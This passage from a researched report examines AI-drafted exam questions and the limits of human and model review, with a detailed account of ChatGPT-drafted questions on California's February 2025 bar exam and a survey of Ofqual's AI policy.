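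Second, relevance is partly a matter of choice. The profession decides whether to expect a new lawyer to know the home-state exception. An LLM might predict the committee's decision accurately, but the committee has the authority to change that decision.

### One expert and four models

*STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared an expert's reviews with those of LLMs. STAIR-AIG is a tool for reviewing AI-drafted questions on critical thinking. It calculates measures such as sentence length and reading level, then shows the reviewer the passage, the question and each answer option separately. The reviewer marks each part as unsuitable, in need of revision or ready to use, and can comment on it or rewrite it.

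One expert reviewed 24 questions for pupils in grades 7 and 8. Each question had 6 or 10 answer options, more than the real test uses, so reviewers could keep the best. Four OpenAI models rated the same questions with closely matching instructions.

| Reviewer | Questions ready to use (of 24) | Questions unsuitable | Passages unsuitable (of 24) | Answer options unsuitable (of 216) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
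| Human expert | 7 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| o1-mini | 6 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 17 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues describe the models as lenient, and none of them rejected a passage or a question as a whole. But GPT-4o rejected twice as many answer options as the expert did, and o1-mini rated slightly fewer questions ready to use.

The expert found faults that the models often missed. One answer appeared word for word in the passage. Another draft used a definition that did not fit the published literature, and others presented a culturally specific view as universal. Some questions were on the borderline between critical thinking and reading comprehension, so they might have measured the wrong construct.

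No pupils answered the questions, so the study can't show whether the expert or the models judged them better. Agreement with one person is also an unreliable standard, because it can depend on which person is chosen. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a study of software testing, two people and an LLM judged the same 60 cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the LLM's agreement was 0.44 with one person and 0.15 with the other.

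Kim and colleagues kept the expert's ratings separate from the models', which made the comparison cleaner. But this meant they couldn't test whether seeing a model's favourable verdict would have made the expert less critical. They also didn't measure whether the tool saved time.

### How review weakens while reviewers remain

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. The most direct evidence from question writing is a 2026 study by Menze, Radović and Seidel, which Moore and Diana review. It covered 19 teachers and 152 multiple-choice questions. The questions written with AI support had more writing faults, and the teachers interacted less with the system while writing them.

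The study's title attributes the result to automation bias, but Moore and Diana are more cautious. The result is consistent with automation bias but does not prove it, because the tasks came in a fixed order and teachers chose whether to edit. Software also labelled the faults, and on a set of 30 questions it disagreed with the consensus of human raters on 16 percent of the judgements.

The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports on research into how teachers respond to AI-generated grades, though marking is a different task from writing or reviewing questions. Professor Megalokonomou warned that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. If the same is true of exam bodies, staff who volunteer for an AI drafting project may be the wrong choice as sole reviewers of its output.

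Review also becomes less effective when experts have too many drafts to read. The check in the earlier example passed 760 of 1,000 drafts. An expert would need 190 hours to review them at 15 minutes each, which is about what Duolingo's reviewers spent on a reading passage in 2022. If the exam body paid for only 40 hours, the expert would have about three minutes per draft. In that time, the expert could notice a clumsy sentence but could seldom find out whether a court has changed the rule.

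Hurried review is riskier when questions are fluently written, because readers often take clumsy wording as a sign of careless thinking. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, faculty reviewed 260 AI-written questions and rated them on average 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and 4.4 for accuracy, but still discarded a quarter of them. A reviewer who judged mainly by clarity would probably have kept many of the discarded questions.

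Finally, a reviewer who is given a finished draft may start improving it without asking whether its topic is worth testing. Suppose an LLM writes a question about an obscure exception to the thirty-day limit for moving a lawsuit to federal court. The reviewer might correct the citation, shorten the story and strengthen a distractor, even though no new lawyer needs to know the exception. A committee member who starts from the blueprint has to choose a topic worth testing before writing the question.

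In the Singapore trial, Sze and colleagues gave each ChatGPT draft one structured round of editing, which included checking that the distractors reflected realistic mistakes. The edited questions were still worse at separating stronger from weaker candidates than the questions educators wrote themselves. The researchers warn that editing can fix visible problems and leave deeper ones. One remedy is for the software to make reviewers decide whether a question is worth keeping before they can edit it.

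An exam body can have all these problems and still truthfully say that a person approved every question. In *AI in Assessment*, Ravindran gives a similar warning about marking, that adding a human reviewer at the end of an automated process can create "a false sense of assurance". This is the opinion of an industry insider, the co-founder of an education technology company, rather than a finding.

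### When two checks miss the same faults

Of the 760 drafts that passed the first check, 40 were seriously flawed. As before, an independent second check that catches 80 percent of them leaves 8. If the second check tends to miss the same flaws as the first, it might catch only 40 percent, leaving 24.

The developer could easily overlook this difference, because both versions of the second check may catch 80 percent of all 200 flawed drafts.

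| Flawed drafts | Number | Caught by an independent second check | Caught by a second check with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first check | 160 | 128 | 144 |
| Missed by the first check | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| **All** | **200** | **160 (80%)** | **160 (80%)** |
| **Missed by both checks** | | **8** | **24** |

If each second check also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 720 sound drafts, 648 of them pass. A 200-question exam drawn at random from all the drafts that pass would contain about two seriously flawed questions with the independent check and about seven with the other check.

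A model that checks its own drafts is especially likely to miss its own errors. If it wrote a wrong answer key from outdated law, it will probably confirm that key. Moore and Diana describe a study in which Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 both write and revise dental questions. Experts found 44 faults in 43 questions, and GPT-4 found only 12 of the 44. It caught all 7 duplicates but only 1 of 23 off-topic questions and 1 of 6 wrong or missing answers. The study's figures don't show how much better a different model would have done.

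Duan et al. warn that systems in which some AI agents write and others criticise are often designed on the assumption that the critics are reliable. If nobody has compared the critics' verdicts with those of human experts, the system may amplify errors instead of correcting them.

Suárez-Álvarez and colleagues recommend comparing at least two models, but models from different companies can share a bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a study of literature reviews, experts ranked human drafts above machine ones. A judge built on Qwen, a Chinese model, rated the human drafts 310 for overall usefulness and those by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,490. The study suggests that the judge's ratings reflected the fluency typical of LLMs rather than quality. Models that draft and check exam questions could share this bias even if different companies made them.

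The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. An expert who would normally catch 80 percent of the remaining faults, but catches only 40 percent because they trust the first check, also leaves 24 flawed drafts.

Measuring the overlap takes a lot of work. Only about 5 percent of the drafts that pass the first check are flawed, so experts would have to read about 380 of them to find 20 missed faults to test the second check on. It is easier to choose checks that draw on different information, such as an LLM that reads current statutes, a practising specialist and a pretest.

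### What an exam body can lose over several years

An exam can end up favouring questions that are easy to generate. When the Swiss team asked for gynaecology and obstetrics questions, GPT-4o could not produce any in some areas, such as sexual medicine. It also produced too few good ones on important topics such as emergencies, infectious diseases and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The team rejected 27 of the 90 drafts because they demanded too little thought, the most common reason for rejection.

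The emergency medicine study found a similar tendency. Its AI-written questions more often tested remembering and understanding than the human-written ones, which were more likely to require candidates to apply or analyse what they knew. A committee under pressure to fill an exam might accept slightly more recall questions each year without deciding to change what the exam measures.

An exam's mix of topics and skills need not drift when AI drafts some of the questions. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a study in graduate nursing education, ChatGPT's questions were carefully prompted and screened, and they received slightly higher ratings than the educators' questions for the level of thinking they required. The Swiss exam committee limited AI-drafted questions to 12 out of 120 and spread them evenly across the blueprint. An exam body can also track the mix over several years, since the change in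 any one year may be too small to notice.

Exam bodies may also lose people who can write questions. Question writing is a learned skill, and training can improve it quickly. Steele et al. (2025) cite a study in which one training session reduced the rate of writing faults from 27.7 to 15 percent. If LLMs write every draft, new committee members will practice correcting questions but not thinking up scenarios, which the law professor Timothy Davis called the hardest part of the work.

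In Lorié and Dadey's terms, the exam body would then become more dependent on the AI system, because its experts could no longer take over when the drafts were poor. The experts might also become worse reviewers, because someone who has struggled to write four plausible options is probably better at noticing weak ones.

The size of this loss is uncertain because none of these studies followed item writers for several years. Reviewing many drafts alongside candidates' answers might even teach some skills faster than writing a few questions a year. One medical school's course on writing questions with AI also taught clinicians the principles of good question writing and how to use item statistics, according to an account published by AALHE, an American association for assessment in higher education. Exam bodies could also ask every reviewer to write a few questions a year from scratch.

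### Ways to divide the work

People can write the drafts and have software check them. Lorié and Dadey describe a proposal by Lottridge in which question writers choose how to use AI, then receive feedback on each draft's similarity to existing questions, match to the curriculum, vocabulary, predicted difficulty and possible bias. Writers keep their skills and know why each key is correct. But this approach saves less drafting time, and the feedback may not improve the questions much. Moore and Diana describe a study by Iembo and colleagues of 36 questions before and after revision with ChatGPT's help. Ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference, but four of the study's own authors, who had first agreed on how to apply the criteria, preferred the revised versions.

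If software drafts questions and people check them, the time savings can be much larger. In the emergency medicine study, drafting took 2 hours with AI and 71 hours without it, while review took 15 hours with AI and 17 without it. Nearly all the saving came from drafting, and expert review took up most of the time that remained. An exam body that wanted to save more time would be tempted to cut review, which protects it from bad drafts.

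The amount of review also depends on how many drafts reviewers keep. The pathology reviewers kept 42 percent of the drafts unchanged and another 33 percent after editing. In *Augment, Don't Automate*, Jongkind, Otto and colleagues report that reviewers at the University of Amsterdam's medical faculty considered 30 percent of drafts usable without changes. These figures reflect the reviewers' standards as well as the quality of the drafts, so an exam body can't assume that its own rate will be similar.

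In a third arrangement, an expert writes the original question and an LLM produces variations on it. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 in the development of family medicine residency examinations* compared average quality ratings for several methods. Expert-written questions scored 3.46, AI "clones" 3.45, AI questions that people had edited 3.41, and new AI questions 3.23. The differences are small, and the scores are reviewers' ratings, not candidates' results. Clones also carry the same risks of repetition and leaks as templates.

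The exam body can hide from reviewers whether a person or an AI drafted each question. This should reduce both excessive trust in AI and prejudice against it. It is also feasible, because experts are poor at guessing where a question came from. The nurse educators in *Can AI Write MCQs?* were right 51.4 percent of the time, about the same as chance.

The Swiss exam is the best test of blind review in these studies. About 15 specialists knew that some questions came from AI but not which ones. They discussed each question and revised or rejected it.

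| Stage | AI-drafted questions | New expert-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 90 | 25 |
| Sent to the review board | 45 | 23 |
| Approved by the board | 23 | 15 |
| Used in the exam | 12 | 14 |
| Average facility | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The board approved 51 percent of the AI drafts it saw and 65 percent of the experts' drafts, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the filtering had happened earlier, when staff rejected half the AI drafts. In the exam, which 304 doctors took, the two kinds of question discriminated between stronger and weaker candidates about equally well. But the AI-drafted questions were easier, and more of them had no distractor chosen by at least 5 percent of candidates. Blind review did not prevent either problem, even though the committee had picked the AI questions it considered best.

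Hiding a draft's origin from reviewers also has a drawback, since reviewers who know that an LLM wrote it can look for faults typical of LLMs. A compromise is to hide the proposed key and explanation until the reviewer has answered the question, so that the reviewer reaches an independent answer before reading a fluent argument for the LLM's answer.

These studies used different exams, models and standards, so they can't show which review method is best. Moore and Diana propose comparing unaided review with review supported by software flags, by flags with explanations, and by suggested revisions. They would count the faults each method removes and introduces, and measure reviewers' time. They also recommend recording the suggestions that reviewers reject, because a high acceptance rate may only mean that reviewers trust the software too much.

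An exam body can test its reviewers by planting faulty questions among the real drafts. Twenty planted faults are too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80 percent from one who catches 70 percent. But a reviewer who finds only 8 of the 20 almost certainly isn't catching 80 percent of such faults, and may be tired, overloaded or too trusting. The planted faults should resemble those that get through in practice, such as a wrong key with a persuasive explanation, or a question the exam body dropped after an earlier exam. Staff must keep a secure list of the planted questions so that none reaches a candidate.

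## The California bar exam of February 2025

In February 2025 the State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, gave a new bar exam to about 4,200 people. ChatGPT had drafted 29 of the exam's 200 multiple-choice questions, and 23 of those counted towards candidates' scores. Lawyers reviewed the drafts before the exam, but the review was rushed and understaffed.

The fullest account is the California State Auditor's report of July 9, 2026. Statistics on individual questions come from the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition filed on April 29, 2025. The Auditor could not determine how reliable the State Bar's question-tracking data were, so some of the audit's counts may be slightly inaccurate.

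### Six months to build a question set

The State Bar changed its exam mainly to save money. The fund that pays for its exams was running out, and in May 2024 the State Bar estimated that two exams with a remote option would cost $4.4 million, compared with $8.4 million in person. NCBE, whose questions California had always used, does not allow them in remote exams, so the State Bar needed its own.

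The State Bar began looking for a supplier in January 2024 and received one valid response, from the test-preparation company Kaplan. In May, two days before the State Bar's board was due to discuss the contract, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) wrote to Kaplan to make sure it would not use NCBE's copyrighted material. Kaplan asked for a delay, and the two sides did not sign until August 9. Kaplan would have preferred to start with the July 2025 exam. The August signing left six months to write and check a full set of questions for February, while NCBE may take up to three years to develop its questions.

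The State Bar could still have bought NCBE's questions until November 1. It had planned to try out some of its own questions in October, but the trial did not take place until November 8 and 9. The State Bar therefore gave up the option of buying NCBE's questions a week before it had any data on its own.

The contract with Kaplan called for roughly equal numbers of questions in seven subjects but did not list the topics within them. It also let Kaplan use questions from the bank for California's first-year exam, which some law students must take. That exam covers contracts, torts and criminal law, so Kaplan concentrated on the other four subjects.

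The first-year bank had no questions on six criminal law topics, including searches, confessions and the exclusion of illegally obtained evidence. These six topics made up half of the bar exam's criminal law outline. The bank also covered only part of negligence, which made up half of the torts outline. Staff discovered the gaps in mid-October, when they began working out how many questions each topic needed, whereas NCBE sets this blueprint before drafting questions.

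### How ChatGPT's drafts got onto the exam

By then staff had already asked another contractor, ACS Ventures, for questions. ACS was the State Bar's psychometric consultant, hired to advise on and analyse its exams. In August it had recommended trying out 49 questions in November instead of the 35 in Kaplan's contract. Nobody amended the contract, and in late September staff asked ACS to supply the other 14, two for each subject. On October 30 a manager emailed ACS to ask it to fill the topic gap as well. Staff had assumed that Kaplan was too busy.

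ACS wrote prompts for the topics staff had listed and ran them through ChatGPT. It edited the drafts into a standard structure but did not check whether they were accurate, free of bias or suitable for new lawyers. The final exam included 11 of ACS's 14 trial questions and 18 newer ones.

Staff did not tell the executive director, the Committee of Bar Examiners or the board that ACS was writing questions or using AI. Two admissions officials had discussed AI drafting with ACS as early as May 2024, but nobody still at the State Bar could tell the Auditor who made the decision. ACS's contract did not cover question writing and, unlike Kaplan's, had no terms on the use of AI.

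The Supreme Court of California, which must approve major changes to the exam, approved these on October 22 after reading a petition that named only Kaplan as the question writer. The same month, the Court recommended that the State Bar look into new technologies such as AI, so it might have approved the use of AI if the State Bar had proposed it openly. The Auditor writes that using AI to develop questions was "not inherently problematic" and criticises the State Bar for doing it without a structured process or its leaders' knowledge.

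### Three checks, all weakened

The State Bar had three ways to catch bad questions: panels of lawyers, a subject expert and a trial on real test takers.

Of the panels' 17 members, nine worked at law schools, six were recently licensed lawyers and two were other legal experts. One of the 17 had an inactive licence. They judged each question's topic, accuracy, level and possible bias without knowing who had written it. Staff recruited the first panelists through people they knew and later used lists of recent licensees, but documented no selection criteria. In its petition, the State Bar points out that NCBE sought a similar mix of people for a NextGen committee. But that committee was advising on the scope of a new exam, which takes different knowledge from checking whether an answer is legally correct.

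After the panels, one expert reviewed the questions in all seven subjects, in eight batches. NCBE uses 14 outside experts for the same number of subjects. The State Bar could not explain to the Auditor why it had hired only one. More experts seem to have been available. When the State Bar advertised for them in April 2025, over 110 law teachers applied in just over a week.

The expert also did not review 23 questions from the November trial before the State Bar finalised the paper in January. Staff had not had time to send them to him before the trial, and afterwards they didn't want anyone to edit them, because a changed question might perform differently. The questions were among the best performers, and the State Bar planned to use them as benchmarks for the others. It later left four of them out of the scoring, two because the expert thought they might be legally wrong.

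He raised those doubts in a final review of all 200 questions, which the State Bar requested 12 days before the exam. He found 60 questions that needed small corrections to wording or grammar and six with possible legal errors. Staff corrected none of them because they had already printed the papers and loaded the questions into the testing software. The State Bar told the Supreme Court that at least one expert had reviewed every question before the exam, which was true only because of this final review.

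The November trial covered 49 questions, and the State Bar used the best 35 on the bar exam. About 4,000 people took part, and they had good reason to try because answering at least 28 questions correctly earned them a bonus on their bar exam score. The other 165 questions appeared on the exam without a pretest.

After the exam, the State Bar excluded 29 questions from scoring. The panels had found issues with 17 of them. The expert had seen 25 in his first review and passed them all after making his own revisions. In his final review, he considered 16 of the 29 acceptable, seven in need of minor changes and six possibly inaccurate. He had passed four of those six in his first review, so he had either missed any error in them or a later edit had introduced it.

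The Auditor argues that this process should have identified nearly all the questions with issues. That is a demanding standard, because reviewers can't reliably predict how candidates will answer. Nor were the removed questions necessarily bad. The State Bar had always planned to leave out 25, as NCBE does, and one removed question had a discrimination of 0.30, well above the exam's average. The audit also doesn't report how many of the 171 scored questions the panels had criticised. If they criticised 59 percent of those too, their comments didn't help predict which questions would fail.

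### How the AI-drafted questions performed

ACS analysed the answers and flagged 40 questions for poor statistics. Of these, 23 had low or negative discrimination, 14 were too hard, 9 were too easy and 12 had too many options that hardly anyone chose. Eighteen had more than one problem. The table compares the three sources.

| | Drafted with ChatGPT | Kaplan | First-year bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
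| Flagged for poor statistics | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Possible legal error | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Mean facility, scored questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Mean discrimination, scored questions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Mean discrimination, all questions | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The gap in flags is very unlikely to be chance. If the 40 flags had fallen on the 200 questions at random, the AI-drafted set would have received about 29 × 40/200 = 5.8 of them. The chance of 13 or more is

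Σ C(40, k) × C(160, 29 − k) / C(200, 29), for k from 13 to 29, ≈ 0.0009,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That is less than one in a thousand.

The removals alone are weak support for blaming the AI, because the difference in removal rates could easily be chance. The State Bar removed 6 of the 29 AI-drafted questions (21 percent) and 23 of the other 171 (13 percent). If it had picked the 29 questions to remove at random, there would be a 22 percent chance that six or more were AI-drafted. When the petition became public, the Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025) reported that AI-written questions were more likely to be thrown out.

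But the State Bar removed some questions for serious faults and others as routine trimming. All six of the AI-drafted questions it removed had negative discrimination, compared with 11 of the other 23. If negative discrimination were unrelated to AI drafting, the chance of at least six of these 17 questions being AI-drafted would be about 2 percent.

In one AI-drafted criminal law question, 34 percent of candidates chose the key and 50 percent chose another option. The question's discrimination was −0.15, meaning that stronger candidates tended to do worse on it. In two more questions, more candidates chose a distractor than the key, and stronger candidates again tended to choose the distractor. A wrong key or a second defensible answer would produce this pattern, although neither the State Bar nor the Auditor says whether anyone found either problem.

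The State Bar's comparison makes the AI-drafted questions look better than they were because it averages only the scored questions. Among those, the AI-drafted questions discriminated nearly as well as the rest. The last row of the table includes the removed questions, using the values printed in the petition, and the gap roughly doubles. An exam body deciding whether to use machine drafts needs the second comparison because it can't know in advance which questions it will have to remove.

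After the worst questions were removed, 7 of the 23 AI-drafted questions that still counted toward scores had flags, compared with 12 of the other 148. On two of the seven, 96 percent of candidates answered correctly. On another, only 18 percent chose the keyed answer, fewer than random guessing would produce, while 56 percent chose the same wrong option.

The expert found six possible legal errors, all in questions from Kaplan or the first-year bank and none in the 29 that ChatGPT drafted. This result favours the AI-drafted questions, but with so few errors it could be luck. If ChatGPT's questions had been exactly as prone to such errors as the others, there would still have been about a 40 percent chance of finding none among them.

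### Why they may have done worse

Besides having a different author, ChatGPT's drafts often covered different topics from the others, because ACS's main task was to fill gaps. The California State Auditor's *Sources of February 2025 Bar Exam Questions, Issues, and Removals From Scoring* (2026) breaks the flags down by subject.

| Subject | AI-drafted questions flagged | Other questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
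| Criminal law and procedure | 8 of 14 | 1 of 15 |
| Torts | 4 of 7 | 7 of 21 |
| Contracts | 1 of 2 | 3 of 28 |
| Other four subjects | 0 of 6 | 16 of 107 |

Only one of the 15 other criminal law questions was flagged, so the subject was not difficult for everyone. But 11 of those 15 came from the first-year bank, which had nothing on the missing topics. The AI-drafted questions probably dealt mostly with searches, confessions and similar matters, and the others mostly with crimes and defences. If candidates knew less about criminal procedure, or if good questions on it are harder to write, Kaplan's lawyers might have struggled with it too.

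Pretesting also mattered, and it should have helped the AI-drafted set, because 11 of its 29 questions had been through the November trial, compared with 24 of the other 171. The AI-drafted questions did well in that trial, with 11 of 14 making the final paper, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 35. The eight AI-drafted questions in subjects other than criminal law and torts had probably all been through the trial, and only one of them was flagged in February. Most of the 21 in criminal law and torts were new, and 12 of the 21 were flagged. A pretest might therefore have removed much of the difference before any answer counted.

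The drafts also received unequal legal review before the panels saw them. Kaplan's lawyers wrote and edited its questions over several rounds, then revised them again after the panels commented. ACS, a measurement company, checked only the structure of its drafts. A lawyer using the same software might have written more precise prompts and rejected bad questions immediately. The first-year questions had few flags even though they didn't go back to Kaplan for revision either, but they came from an established bank.

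Questions from every source were prepared in haste. Kaplan's last batch of 142 questions was not due until December 1, and the State Bar finalised the exam paper on January 10. The drafts written to fill gaps went from request to final paper in at most ten weeks, while the one expert was also working through Kaplan's questions.

The comparison therefore tests an entire workflow, in which a contractor without legal expertise prompts a chatbot late in the process and passes the results to overloaded reviewers. It can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT. The version ACS used is also two years old, and newer models would probably make fewer legal mistakes.

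### One contractor in several roles

ACS drafted questions, designed the validation process, ran the panels that judged the drafts, analysed the results and chose which questions to leave out. The Auditor says that this arrangement made it appear that one company had influenced every stage, and the State Bar accepts that it increased the risk of a perceived conflict of interest. The Auditor does not report that ACS favoured its own work.

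The published figures don't show clear favouritism. ACS removed every question with negative discrimination, including six of its own. It then had to remove eight more of the remaining 183 to reach the planned total of 175. None of the eight was AI-drafted, but a random choice would have produced that result about a third of the time.

Two decisions about criminal law questions show why independence still matters. ACS dropped a first-year question with a discrimination of 0.04 but kept one of its own with a discrimination of 0.03. It may have had a good reason, since its own question was closer to the middle of the target range for facility and may have covered a topic the exam needed. An outside analyst could have made the same choice without raising doubts about the motive.

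### The technical failures were a separate problem

Most of the public anger was about the testing software, which had nothing to do with who wrote the questions. The company Meazure Learning ran the exam, both remotely and at test centres. In a survey after the exam, 53 percent of respondents reported crashes and 57 percent reported freezes. Echelman (2026), in *Audit*, reports that at one point test takers could see other people's answers.

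These failures led to the score adjustments. ACS had recommended a pass mark of 120 correct answers out of 171 for the multiple-choice section, and the Committee of Bar Examiners lowered it to 114. ACS also estimated scores for missing answers. After the results came out, the State Bar gave candidates the higher of two marks on some essays and replaced low marks on the performance test with essay marks. Together the changes raised the pass rate from about 36 percent to 65 percent. The rise is not evidence that the AI-drafted questions were either good or bad.

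Crashes would also have worsened the questions' statistics, because distracted candidates make more random mistakes. But crashes affected questions from every source, so they don't explain well why some sources had more questions flagged than others. The clearest case of a technical fault distorting a question's statistics involved a Kaplan question on constitutional law, which showed negative discrimination after only a small number of people were able to answer it.

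The exam did not save money. It cost $5.1 million, while the two exams held each year had averaged $7.7 million together, and refunds and fee waivers reduced revenue by at least $4 million. The State Bar settled its claims against the company in the summer of 2026. Test takers reached a separate settlement a month later, which Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam* puts at $1.35 million.

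### What critics said and how the State Bar answered

Complaints about the questions began before the public knew about the use of AI. In March 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Bar exam committee latest to face public wrath of botched test* (2025), commenters said that some questions had two correct answers and others had none. They blamed Kaplan, and may have been partly right, because questions that ChatGPT did not write contained six possible legal errors.

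The State Bar disclosed the use of AI in an April news release. In remarks to the Los Angeles Times that Newsday also carried, Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the law school of the University of California, Irvine, said: "Having the questions drafted by non-lawyers using artificial intelligence is just unbelievable." In the Daily Journal's *State Bar used AI to write exam questions, suggests lower pass score*, she said that many candidates had noticed typos and strange language. Typos are more likely to come from human editing than from ChatGPT, and the State Bar did not have the questions copy-edited. Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025) reports that the State Bar's executive director, Leah Wilson, admitted learning of some of the errors from Reddit.

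The State Bar defended the questions by saying that all of them had gone through the same panels and expert review, and that the 171 scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, above its target of 0.80. The reliability figure is correct, but it is weak evidence about the AI-drafted questions, which made up only 13 percent of the scored set. Reliability was still 0.87 with all 200 questions included, even though 17 of them had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger candidates tended to do worse on them than weaker ones. High overall reliability therefore can't show that any particular group of questions was sound.

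It also defended scoring 19 of the 40 flagged questions. Dropping them all would have left some topics thinly covered, and a very hard question need not be unfair if the pass mark allows for it. The panel that advised on the pass mark judged how many of the questions a minimally competent lawyer should answer correctly. This argument is reasonable for questions that are merely too easy or too hard, but weaker for those with discrimination near zero, which count toward the blueprint's coverage of a topic without measuring much knowledge of it. By that stage the State Bar had no better questions to replace them.

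### Changes since the exam

The Supreme Court ordered the State Bar to return to in-person testing. The State Bar separated the staff who develop exams from those who administer them. In June 2025, the Committee of Bar Examiners approved a plan for 21 subject experts, three for each subject. The committee also adopted written criteria for choosing panelists, which the Supreme Court approved that December. The State Bar promised professional copy-editing as the last step of review.

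Under a framework from November 2025, State Bar staff may use AI to develop or draft bar exam questions only with the board's approval. This closes the gap that let ChatGPT's drafts reach the exam. When the audit came out, however, the State Bar still had no general rule requiring staff to refer other major changes in exam development to its leaders.

The Auditor made six recommendations, and the State Bar agreed with all of them. Four directly concern the exam questions. The State Bar should decide the topics and their proportions before drafting begins, and put every question through a standard review, whatever its source, with enough time to make corrections. It should also separate the roles of contractors and require staff to report major changes. The other two recommendations concern the testing of new exam software and managers' approval of work outside a contract's scope.

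On July 15, 2026, six days after the audit, the Supreme Court decided that California would adopt NCBE's NextGen exam from July 2028. This relieves the State Bar of most question writing, but it will still develop an additional California component in seven content areas. The Court expects to decide in July 2027 whether that component will form part of the bar exam.

All six recommendations were still pending when the State Bar gave its 60-day update, published in the California State Auditor's *Recommendations*. The State Bar planned to present the Committee with a new framework for developing exams in October 2026 and to have it in force by November 20. It was also rewriting its purchasing rules to prohibit vendors from evaluating or validating their own work. The State Bar's next progress report to the Auditor is due in January 2027.

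## How exam bodies and regulators have approached these tools

Staff at the State Bar of California now need their board's approval before they use AI to draft bar exam questions. England's exam regulator and the European Union are stricter about AI that marks answers or watches candidates for cheating than about AI that helps write an exam.

### England: strict on marking, more open on drafting

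Ofqual regulates qualifications in England. It oversees about 240 awarding organisations, including the exam boards, which issue about 11 million certificates a year. In a policy paper on AI, Ofqual (2024) adopted a "precautionary principle", under which it guards against inappropriate uses of AI in the most critical processes but stays open to new uses that comply with its rules.

The clearest limits concern marking and invigilation. In September 2023 Ofqual told awarding organisations that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work, because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It was also concerned about bias, errors and a lack of transparency in AI marking. AI may still support human markers, for example by checking their work. In December 2023 Ofqual added that AI was unlikely to be acceptable as the only remote invigilator. Ofqual (2026) repeated the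 marking rule in a January working paper on the benefits and risks of AI marking.

The 2024 policy has no matching rule for drafting questions, and Ofqual did not introduce a separate approval step for drafting tools. An exam board that uses an LLM to draft questions must still meet Ofqual's general rules, which require valid assessments, secure papers and as little bias as possible. Before using a new idea widely, a board can ask Ofqual's innovation service, launched in late 2023, how the idea would fit the rules.

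Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, similarly distinguishes between using AI before and after students sit an exam. He told MPs he saw "lots and lots of opportunities" for AI beforehand, such as checking the quality of exam papers and comparing them from year to year to maintain standards, as reported in Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*. He was more cautious about marking, because students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark.

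There is good reason for this difference, because experts can correct or discard a bad draft before any student sees it, whereas an automatic mark immediately affects somebody's result. However, a faulty question affects everyone who takes the paper, while a marking error may affect one student, who can ask for a review. Exam boards generally don't pretest GCSE and A-level questions, so expert review is the main protection. Boards set grade boundaries after the exam and can allow for a paper that was too hard, but they can't use the boundaries to compensate only the students whom a badly worded question confused.

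Ofqual's definition of AI also seems to exclude some drafting software. Ofqual follows the UK government in treating AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous", meaning that a tool can go beyond its original purpose and make decisions without a person. Computer marking that follows a scheme fixed by human experts does not count. Template-based question generation probably doesn't either, because an expert writes the phrases and the rules. Templates can still produce faulty questions, so a board has reason to check their output carefully whether or not Ofqual would count the software as AI.

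### What changed in July 2026

Ofqual published a new version of the policy on 16 July 2026. It kept the five objectives of fairness for students, validity, security, public confidence and innovation, but changed the emphasis. The new summary mentions efficiency, productivity and growth, and the policy's first stated aim is to enable "safe AI driven innovation and growth in the sector". The business secretary joined the education and science secretaries in requesting the document.

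The new version covers the use of AI by both awarding organisations and students. According to RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*, awarding organisations' use includes assessment design, specifically generating questions and the passages or pictures that go with them. RM sells exam software, so it has a commercial interest in how boards read the policy. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British association for teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual as saying its regulatory approach "remains the same". Boards can therefore probably keep developing drafting tools under the general rules, and the ban on using AI as the sole marker still applies.

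BATOD also invited members to raise points about deaf education for its collective response to Ofqual. This gives people who know the needs of deaf students a way to influence the policy, but not the say on individual questions that a place on a fairness panel would give them.

Supporters of wider use want Ofqual to move faster from policy to practice. The e-Assessment Association, whose members include awarding organisations and technology providers, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that evidence should come partly from "real operational experience". It points out that human judgement in assessment is also inconsistent, which is why exam bodies already use several checks. The response gives no figures for question writing. Its only figure is for marking, where one system agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 percent of the time.

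Evidence from real use would avoid the weaknesses of trials with volunteers, but Ofqual also wants to keep untested technology out of the highest-stakes processes. An exam board can meet both aims by pretesting a few AI-drafted questions as unscored items in a live exam, though this means a longer paper or fewer questions that count.

Ofqual's 2024 policy did not require exam boards to tell students when software had drafted a question. In it, Ofqual committed to researching what students, teachers, parents and the public think about AI in the design, delivery and marking of qualifications. A board that says nothing until something goes wrong risks losing public confidence, as the State Bar of California found when it disclosed its use of ChatGPT two months after the exam.

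### AQA moves from advice against to a trial

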